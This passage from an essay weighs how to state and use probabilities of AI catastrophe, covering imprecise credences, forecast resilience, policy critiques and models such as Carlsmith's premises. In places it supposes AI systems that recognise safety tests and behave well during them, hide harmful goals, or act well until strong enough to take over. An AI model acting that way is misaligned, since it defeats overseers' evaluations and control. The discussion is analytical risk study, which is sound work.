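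White finds this absurd. She knows before she looks that either result will leave her with the full range, so it seems she should have that range already. The usual reply is to look at the committee members individually. A member who is 90% sure of X moves to 90% for heads on seeing "X" and to 10% on seeing "not X", which average to the member's original 50%. The range is the same after either result, but the members' positions within it differ. *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, not only in those that use imprecise credences.

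Dilation seems less strange when people disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that a new AI system is dangerous at exactly 20%. Safe systems pass a safety test 80% of the time. She can't say how often dangerous ones pass, because they might recognise the test and behave well during it, so she allows anything from 40% to 100%. If the system passes, Bayes' rule gives her a range of 11% to 24%. If it fails, her range is 0% to 43%. Either result widens her credence from a single number to a range, because she doesn't know whether a pass is evidence of safety or of danger.

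A colleague who settles on 70% as the pass rate of dangerous systems would move to 18% after a pass and 27% after a failure. The test is useful to him only because he relies on a figure he can't defend, while she may get no use out of it until someone studies how dangerous systems behave in tests. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information has a positive expected value for people with exact credences. Dilation undermines that result for people with ranges, though defenders of ranges have recovered part of it.

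Someone who starts with a credence range of 0% to 100% in an AI takeover would still have that range after any amount of inconclusive evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each committee member's odds by the strength of the evidence, so a member at 0% stays at 0%, a member at 100% stays at 100%, and the members in between still fill the rest of the range.

Evidence does change ranges slightly narrower than 0% to 100%. If Hinton's 1% to 99% for an AI takeover were an imprecise credence, evidence nine times as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't would change it to between 8.3% and 99.9%. Raising the lower end above 50% would require evidence more than 99 times as likely. Walley was untroubled that evidence leaves complete ignorance unchanged, since he considered it a trivial state of little practical use, and the philosopher Susanna Rinard denies that anyone should ever be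 in it.

But if a range has to stop short of 0% and 100%, someone must decide where. Choosing a lower limit of 1% over 2% is as hard to justify as choosing an exact credence of 14% over 15%. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, concedes this in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), a defence of imprecise beliefs. He thinks that the true limits are vague and that no formal model will capture them perfectly, but that a range with arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than a single number.

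### An exact number and how far it might move

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find the answer silly, and Clifton concludes that the real question is how imprecise a belief should be. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), the physician Gregory Lewis instead advises people to report their best guess unrounded and say how much they would expect it to change.

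Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12%. If she rounds this to 10% to avoid seeming overconfident, every later calculation that uses it will be off by one sixth. Research on forecasting tournaments found that sorting probabilities into seven levels made everyone's Brier scores significantly worse, even those of mediocre forecasters. Superforecasters also lost accuracy when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 10%, but ordinary forecasters showed no significant loss. Lewis suspects that they did lose a little and that the studies were too small to detect it.

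The idea that credences differ in resilience goes back at least to a 1977 paper by Brian Skyrms. Two people might both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 14%. Nadia has studied the arguments for years and thinks another month's work would leave her at either 12% or 16%, with equal chances. Tom began reading last week and thinks that after a month's work he would have a 75% chance of ending at 2% and a 25% chance of ending at 50%. Both averages are 14%, but Nadia expects to move by 2 percentage points, and Tom by 18 on average.

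Nadia could report "14%, and I expect another month's work to move me by about 2 points". Tom could say "14%, but another month's work would probably take me down to 2%, with a one-in-four chance that it takes me up to 50%". Lewis also suggests a comparison with better forecasters, so Tom might add that he is 95% sure that a panel of superforecasters would have a median between 1% and 50%.

The difference affects what each of them should do next. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. At a 14% risk, buying it has an expected gain of 4. Nadia would buy it whatever she learned from a month's study, so the study is worth nothing to her for this decision. After the same study, Tom would buy it only if his estimate ended at 50%, where the expected gain is 40. He has a one-in-four chance of that, so studying first gives him an average gain of 10. That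 is 6 more than buying now, so if the purchase can wait, the month is worth up to 6 units to him.

A statement about resilience can also be tested, even when nobody can check the estimate itself against outcomes. Tom can do the month's work and see how far his estimate moved. If he predicts such shifts on many topics, he can find out whether he tends to underestimate them, though this won't show whether 14% was right.

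As a commenter on Lewis's post pointed out, the statement has to specify what would change the credence. A credence may be stable under further thought but change sharply after one experiment, or the reverse. Even so, a reader learns more from Lewis's format than from "10% to 20%" alone, which might describe the speaker's own credence or the spread of other people's opinions.

It doesn't satisfy defenders of imprecise credences, because Tom still has an exact credence. He must think a catastrophe more likely than winning a lottery with a 13.9% chance and less likely than winning one with a 14.1% chance, while someone with a range can decline to compare them. Resilience also can't justify the choices people make about Ellsberg's urn, since someone whose credence is exactly 1/3 for both red and blue should be indifferent between Bets I and II, even if their credence in blue is much less resilient.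 DiGiovanni is asking what to believe, and he treats how to report it as a separate question. But for someone publishing an estimate of AI risk, reporting is the immediate problem, and Lewis's format deals with most of it.

### Cluelessness about the long run

A recent argument for imprecision concerns the effects of actions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a predicament she calls complex cluelessness. A person has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would be substantially better than those of another, and other reasons to think they would be substantially worse, but it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

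DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also come too early to help, or bind only careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Even after long thought, someone may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. An exact credence can represent this only as a tie, which any small piece of evidence should break. For example, an open letter in favour of a pause gathered nearly 34,000 signatures. If the count rose to 40,000, a person who was at exactly 50% and gave the signatories any weight would have to favour a pause. DiGiovanni thinks a reasonable person could remain undecided, and an imprecise credence allows that.

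In later essays, including *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni makes the stronger argument that impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. Many of the futures an action might lead to are ones nobody has thought of, a condition he calls unawareness. People who want to do the most good for everyone, across all of space and time, need to compare the total value of these futures, and DiGiovanni argues that nobody understands them well enough to do so.

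In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, invited critiques of this argument. A commenter on the invitation, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026), objected that the fact that exact credences feel arbitrary is no reason to abandon them, since every belief ultimately rests on something that nobody can justify further. DiGiovanni replied that having no reason to choose one number over its neighbours is a strong objection. Grilo (2026) rejected the original argument by appealing to Elga's 2010 paper.

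Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won with an argument that people with imprecise credences can sometimes rule out an action, if no member of the committee would consider it the best. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that in DiGiovanni's approach a single dissenting member can remove a clear preference. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique, and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only modest evidence that his argument is sound.

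Only some of this applies to a probability of AI catastrophe. The complaint that exact numbers are arbitrary does, and if it is right, 14% should become a range. The argument from unawareness is much weaker here. An unforeseen consequence can turn an action's total effect from very good to very bad, with no limit on the size of the effect. A probability stays between 0% and 100%, and estimating it doesn't require valuing the distant future. The estimate can still be too low because of routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed, or too high because of unlisted safeguards. These omissions may widen the range considerably and still allow someone to conclude that the risk is above 1%.

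The effect of a policy on that probability is harder to judge than the probability itself. Suppose one member of the committee thinks a pause would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, and another thinks it would cut the risk from 30% to 28%. The ranges with and without a pause overlap almost completely, yet both members favour the pause. If a third member thinks a pause would raise the risk from 15% to 18%, the committee is split, and the person needs another rule for deciding. An exact estimate of 14% wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because someone can be sure of the current risk and still not know whether a pause would raise or lower it.

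Even if a policy were certain to lower the risk, an impartial altruist could still be clueless about whether it does good overall. DiGiovanni cites writers who suggest that a takeover by a small group of humans could be worse than one by AI, or that the long-run future might turn out badly if humanity survives. These doubts are about the value of avoiding a catastrophe, not its probability. They matter less to someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today.

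## The case for keeping these numbers out of policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use estimates of AI risk to justify laws, whether the estimate is a mean, a median or a range. They do not object to forecasting as research, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find the estimates helpful.

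Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. People forget to ask for evidence about AI because most published probabilities come from an established method. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving the figure from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

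### Past cases, theory and judgment

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a set of comparable cases called a reference class. There is never one correct class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can accept. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been the first of its kind, could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

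People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons for AI extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, the main sources of uncertainty. They concede that every event is unique to some degree, so they argue that AI extinction is too different from any known case, not that it belongs to a separate category.

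A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power AGI would need, which assume it would perform about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it is irrelevant to loss of control.

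The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as an independent source of knowledge, because a forecaster's intuition must draw on past cases or some theory, even if the forecaster can't explain how. They note that in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among superforecasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend allowing for model uncertainty, but this makes the result even more of a guess, since forecasters can't use a model to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

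### Why a good record may not carry over

A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't test the theories behind their estimate of the risk of AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on such a record to believing an excellent election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year.

They add that ordinary scores hardly penalise a forecaster who overestimates rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first will have the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

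These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question had a true probability below 1%. If someone says 1% about events that happen one time in a million, the error could be detected after about 300 questions. This kind of error is hard to see in a normal tournament, which has few questions about such rare events, but a tournament designed for the purpose could find it. The events would still have to be similar enough to an AI takeover for the result to apply to forecasts of one.

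Researchers can also avoid waiting decades for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this worked for questions about Covid-19 policies, but they worry that forecasters with little evidence will start from the medians of the last tournament, so that later estimates agree more closely without being better.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high P(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Combining many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low. In their view, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to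 justify their numbers.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

Forecasters bear the burden of justifying probabilities used to restrict people because, under a principle of liberal democracy, a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on such a probability owes an explanation that someone giving odds on a horse race does not. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and modify would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask why they should give them up.

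The choice of number also matters a great deal when officials use it to calculate expected deaths. A 1% risk of extinction means more than 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means more than 800,000. The higher figure could justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can show which is closer to the truth. They say officials rarely do this calculation in practice. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which turned the number back into the kind of vague feeling that experts had quantified.

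Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, takes the political argument further. He cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls quantified risk assessments "technologies of hubris" because they turn a choice about values into a technical matter on which only certain experts may speak. Even a well-founded estimate of a 10% risk wouldn't settle how much freedom or economic growth a country should give up to lower that risk. But Recht also applies the criticism to forecasts of climate disaster, which are based on physics and long records. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower criticism, since they would let policy rely on a number that someone could justify.

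### The revival of the criticism in 2026

The dispute reached a wider public after Evan Hubinger put the risk at "more than 10%" in September 2026. Gold complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people without technical training hear the figure from a senior Anthropic scientist and assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold, a software engineer, thinks such numbers can help technical people compare their beliefs, but he wants AI researchers to warn the public by describing what could go wrong, without giving a probability.

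In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that only Hubinger's reputation backs his figure. Her article gives his deadline as 2030, although he had said "within the next decade", which suggests that readers remember a percentage better than the conditions attached to it.

*‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) points out that the figures vary widely, and reports that Hubinger had earlier put existential risk from AI at around 80%. Such figures can answer different questions, which supports a complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on a forum where many people are worried about AI. Two people arguing over "doom" may disagree about whether today's kind of AI can reach AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligent, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align.

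Tim Harford has argued that people make forecasts to start conversations, get attention and build reputations, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A risk estimate of 10%, on its own, is as little help to a regulator, as Rheingans-Yoo's urn example showed.

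Some critics also suspect that warnings of extinction are a way to sell AI, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In response, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but it doesn't answer Gold's objection, because a sincere and widely shared estimate can still be a hunch.

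### The defence of judgmental probabilities

Two years earlier, Scott Alexander had defended such numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He rejects the view that a probability has to describe how often something happens in a repeatable process, such as drawing balls from an urn. He first argues that percentages express differences in likelihood better than adverbs do. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but the second would require overturning known physics. Marking such differences with adverbs would take more and more of them, and everyone would have to agree on what each one means.

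On 28 January 2022, for example, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day he spoke and 70% two weeks later. His phrase would have fitted all three figures, but someone deciding whether to leave Kyiv might have acted differently at each.

Alexander responds to the objection that giving a number implies too much knowledge by arguing that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence. In ordinary speech, too, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which many excellent studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Listeners who want to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

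Alexander also thinks that good forecasters' numbers deserve to be called probabilities. Suppose the forecasting team Samotsvety gives an event a 17% chance. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and the estimate changes sensibly with the news. An oil trader would do better using that number than a random one. Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" if anyone objects to the word, and he puts his own for AI destroying humanity before 2100 at 20%.

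He admits that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in those about politics. But he argues that someone who knew nothing would have to say 50%, and hardly anyone does, because people know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention. The 50% starting point is doubtful for the same reason as equal weights on scenarios. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, because people who have weighed the evidence end up somewhere between "seems likely" and "seems crazy", and they can use a number to state where.

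Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They disagree with him about whether anyone has shown skill at estimating the probability of extinction from AI, and about what a government may do with such an estimate. Samotsvety's record makes its 17% estimate worth using for a question about impeachment, but nobody can check a 20% estimate for extinction in the same way. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissing Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points". Yet Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, conveys how high those estimates are by comparing them with a betting market's odds on a presidential nomination, which is also a one-time event.

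### Deciding without a number

A government that leaves a risk estimate out of a policy document still relies on one implicitly, just as people who refuse to choose weights for their models still use some. Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost a thousandth as much as the catastrophe. An expected-value calculation favors the restriction if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower.

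This reply works only against someone who accepts the assumed effect of the restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay fairly asked how they could be confident of that after arguing that forecasts in this area are unreliable. Their claim is also about an event with no reference class and no theory, so by their own standard it needs the same support as the forecasts they reject. They promised to defend it in a later essay.

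The same reader questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's test for good policies, which should suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether the policies should also do well if the risk is high. A test applied only at the low end will favour measures that impose little burden but might be far too weak. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts the upper limit for a techno-optimist estimate near 0.015%. They don't offer that figure as their own estimate of the risk, but it is hard to say which estimates are optimistic without some view of which are reasonable.

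Opponents of using these numbers in policy can argue that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions, because a liberal state needs a reason to restrict people but not to leave them alone. But leaving AI companies alone may put everyone else at risk without their consent, and a reasonable person could reject that too.

Other defenders of precaution say a government needs only a threshold. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a 1% chance that someone will develop, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. An official who accepts this doesn't have to choose between estimates of 5% and 20%. But the threshold can't show which precautions are worth taking, and a sceptic's estimate of one in a million still falls below it.

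### What would count as evidence of skill

Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and forecasts of extinction could in theory become reliable, though they don't expect it. They already accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, as long as the milestones are clear and important. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams, which they think can't even show whether AI will replace workers. They would learn more from forecasts of changes in employment or military spending on AI, published with the reasoning behind them.

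Alexander's description of Samotsvety implies that good numbers are calibrated, agree with those of other skilled forecasters and respond sensibly to news. Nobody can check the calibration of extinction estimates, and skilled forecasters don't agree on them. Researchers could at least check whether people respond consistently to news by asking them in advance how much a particular event would change their estimates.

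AI systems that make forecasts may allow much larger tests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that researchers want to know how quickly this skill fades on harder ones. Policy depends especially on causal questions, such as how much a law would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying these with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens. If AI systems forecast these changes well, that would be evidence of skill at causal judgment in general, though a sceptic could say that a game is a poor guide to superintelligence.

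The forecasting results most relevant to AI risk are discouraging. Alexander says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and an OpenAI model soon solved one. A sceptic can take this as proof that even the best forecasters don't understand AI. Someone worried about AI can answer that the forecasters erred by underestimating, not by exaggerating as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. Neither argument settles how likely humans are to lose control, since progress can be fast without being dangerous.

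Alexander also wants to judge people who avoid numbers by their track records. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he lists times since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, including a 2023 remark doubting that it would "improve exponentially". If a forecaster's past errors are a reason to doubt their estimate of 10%, errors like these should be a reason to doubt someone who says only "unlikely". Pinker's statements are harder to score because he gave no probability and often no deadline.

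Both sides might learn something from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that Tetlock has joined. According to Harford, its AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The smaller disasters are observable, so researchers can score those forecasts. If the frequency of AI disasters fell steadily as their size increased, forecasters could extrapolate to the largest ones, much as astronomers do with asteroids. That would give sceptics something close to the reference class they ask for, but only for accidents and misuse. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over might cause no smaller disasters first, so a low count would not reassure a forecaster who expects that kind of takeover.

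## The case for a confident estimate, high or low

People who are confident that AI risk is high or low see the researcher's 14.0%, an average of three models, as a failure to think the arguments through. Pessimists say she gives too much weight to a model in which AI remains a tool. Sceptics say 10% is too much weight for a speculative story about AI takeover. Both groups accept that the future is hard to predict, but they disagree about which outcome to expect when nobody can predict the details.

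### An uncertain path to a predictable end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. An amateur playing a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, but she can be nearly certain she will lose. Likewise, they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people.

Researchers who give high estimates also think that ignorance can support a confident prediction. Someone who has no idea which of a million lottery tickets will win should be almost sure that hers won't. If only a small share of the goals a superintelligence might have leaves room for humans, people who can't choose its goals should expect a bad one. Soares (2021) makes a similar point about actions in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Humanity would have to use AI for something delicate,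 such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system without causing a disaster, whereas an AI that is indifferent to people has a much wider choice of destructive actions.

The lottery comparison would be fair if developers drew an AI system's goals at random, but they select systems that behave well in training. Soares doubts that this is enough, since evolution selected humans strongly for reproducing and they still invented condoms. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report he was reviewing, replied that evolution wasn't trying to prevent that mismatch, while developers will be. Carlsmith also gives some probability to AI systems simply doing what their developers train them to do. Giving equal probability to a different list of possibilities can also produce the opposite answer, as when the forum commenter weighted every possible future population size equally and got a probability of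 extinction near zero.

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, defends high estimates in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*. He distinguishes activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. A modern aircraft usually crashes only when several independent failures happen at once. A new computer program usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug often exposes another that also crashes it. Langosco thinks failure is the default when people attempt something for the first time or face a competent adversary, and that building AGI involves both.

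Langosco often hears people object that a high estimate is overconfident because humans are bad at predicting new technology. He has heard it from someone whose estimate was 0.5% arguing against about 10%, and from someone at 10% arguing against 90%. The objection can't show which of these numbers is right. If a company's security engineers don't understand the system they are protecting, that is no reason to think it is secure. He would rather hear specific reasons for optimism, for example that countries could agree to delay AGI for 40 years and solve alignment in the meantime.

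Langosco also points out that people who gave a 90% chance in February 2020 that Covid would be a disaster were right, even though they got many details wrong. But he picked this one success afterwards, so it doesn't show how often confident predictions of disaster come true. A commenter raised a more basic problem, that calling AGI a case of default failure already assumes the model of AI that sceptics reject. Langosco agreed that his essay alone shouldn't persuade a sceptic and that the case for default failure has to come from elsewhere. He does establish that unpredictability alone doesn't justify a low estimate, but it doesn't justify a high one either.

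### Why sceptics start near zero

Many sceptics begin with how rarely predictions of catastrophe come true. People have adopted thousands of new technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. Suppose a sceptic therefore starts with a one in 10,000 chance, or 0.01%, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She then reads an argument that it will and can't find a mistake. Clever people can construct persuasive arguments for false conclusions, so she judges that such an argument is only ten times as likely to exist if its conclusion is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises to about 0.1%. To get from 0.01% to 10%, she would need evidence about 1,100 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

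Langosco accepts that the baseline risk from a new technology is close to zero, but he draws a different lesson. Someone at 30% already trusts their own reasoning about AI a great deal, and in his view wouldn't have to trust it much more to reach 90%. Starting from one in 10,000, reaching 30% requires multiplying the odds by about 4,300, and going on to 90% requires a further factor of 21. The first step is much larger, which supports his point, but a factor of 21 still requires a lot of evidence.

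Some sceptics in forecasting studies reason similarly. They find no specific flaw in the case for AI catastrophe but give it little weight, because abstract arguments with many steps often turn out to be wrong in unexpected ways. This may help explain why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament kept their low estimates after debating AI experts, although the two groups agreed on many questions about future AI.

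Even Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, admits to such doubts about his own argument. It seems to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. He also thinks he may be biased because most of the people he talks to most about AI risk are worried about it.

But a low prior depends on what AI is compared to. The prior is near zero if AI is one more technology. Comparing AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species suggests a much higher prior, given what has happened to chimpanzees now that humans control their habitats. Carlsmith considers that comparison suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while humans can influence how they build AI.

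The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a sceptical conclusion by examining a common argument that AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this idea shows much less than a case for catastrophe requires. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks a claim that strong needs an equally strong argument.

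Thorstad doesn't think evidence of misalignment is enough to expect an AI takeover. A system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. In one experiment, an AI agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He notes that this was a very simple system, and that current language models can explain why that behaviour would be a mistake. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

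That answer shows that the model understands what people want, but it doesn't show what a more capable system would do if it had the chance to act. Thorstad himself notes that a system with harmful goals might have reasons to hide them. His objections to the published arguments may still be right, but a sceptic also needs a low prior to get from "nobody has shown that the risk is high" to an estimate near zero.

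### What each side expects if it is wrong

A confident estimate, whether high or low, includes a judgment about how large the risk is if the main argument fails. Langosco describes a pessimist whose model implies a 99% risk, but who lowers the estimate to 90% because the model is probably wrong in some way. Suppose the pessimist gives the model a 70% chance of being right. Under the formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used for the collider, the overall estimate is then 90% only if the risk is 69% when the model is wrong.

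Langosco's pessimist gives such a high figure because they expect most technical surprises to be bad. If safety researchers are badly wrong about what the first AGI will look like, their preparations are less likely to work. The pessimist lowers the estimate from 99% to 90% because of specific hopes, such as more government action or faster progress in understanding how AI systems work.

A sceptic might give the same model only a 1% chance of being right. Her overall estimate is then 2% if she thinks the risk is 1% when the model is wrong, and about 50% if she thinks it is 50%. Her estimate depends almost entirely on how much risk she thinks remains if the pessimist's argument fails.

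A commenter on Langosco's essay explained why that world might be safe by comparing AGI to a bomb made from a hypothetical explosive chemical. The main doubt is whether anyone could make or store the chemical, or whether it would explode at all, rather than whether people could defuse the bomb. The pessimist's mistake is good news if godlike AI is impossible or very capable systems turn out to be easy to align, but it may be bad news if the mistake is about which safety methods will work. Even Soares gets most of his hope from the possibility of a surprise he hasn't thought of.

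### Even odds on every layer

Equal weights on scenarios depend on how someone divides them up, and so do even odds on open questions. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much, using a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. Their model has four layers of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all of them fail:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
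- Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable systems that do have the goal of destroying humanity.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But some methods of oversight, the last layer, rely on aligned AI to watch other AI, so they are unavailable once alignment has failed. Grossi divides oversight's original 50% chance of working equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, which leaves a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing. The probability of catastrophe rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.375%.

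| How the possibilities are divided | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four layers with even odds | 6.25% |
| Oversight split into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't | 9.375% |
| Oversight split three ways, with a research ban as another method | 10.4% |
| Four original layers plus one for unknown ways to survive | 3.125% |
| Four original layers plus four for unknown ways to survive | 0.39% |

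Grossi describes the change from 6.25% to 9.375% as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is a 50% increase. His assumptions also conflict. He says aligned AI would make oversight possible, and he gives alignment a 50% chance of working at that stage. Oversight through aligned AI must then also have a 50% chance, but he gives it 25%. So even a careful attempt to treat every possibility equally can produce inconsistent probabilities.

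Unknown ways to survive make a larger difference. One extra layer with even odds of working halves the risk to 3.125%. If that layer turns out to be four different ways to survive, each with even odds, the risk drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for a number or even a range here, and that any probability of catastrophe must be conditional on an assumption about the unknown ways to survive.

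The model could also have left out dangers. Suppose one unlisted route to catastrophe, which none of the four layers would block, also has even odds of happening. Humanity then survives only if at least one layer holds and the unlisted danger doesn't happen. The chance of that is 0.9375 × 0.5, or 46.9%, so the risk is 53.1%. An even-odds rule can therefore give estimates from 0.39% to 53.1%, depending on which unknown possibilities the model includes.

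Grossi acknowledges that the principle behind these calculations, that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities, is controversial. People don't have to give a layer even odds if they have evidence about it, though nobody has evidence about survival routes that no one has thought of. Evidence may also show that the layers affect one another. For example, Grossi suggests that a failed attempt to ban AI research might leave people with outdated methods of oversight when powerful AI arrives anyway.

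### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, which supplied the six steps in Froolow's simulation, concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith used his judgment, rather than even odds, to estimate the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were true.

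Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which asked outside reviewers to do the same. Twelve of their reviews appear in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). The reviewers included Thorstad, the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
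|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 77% | 65% | 25% | 75% |
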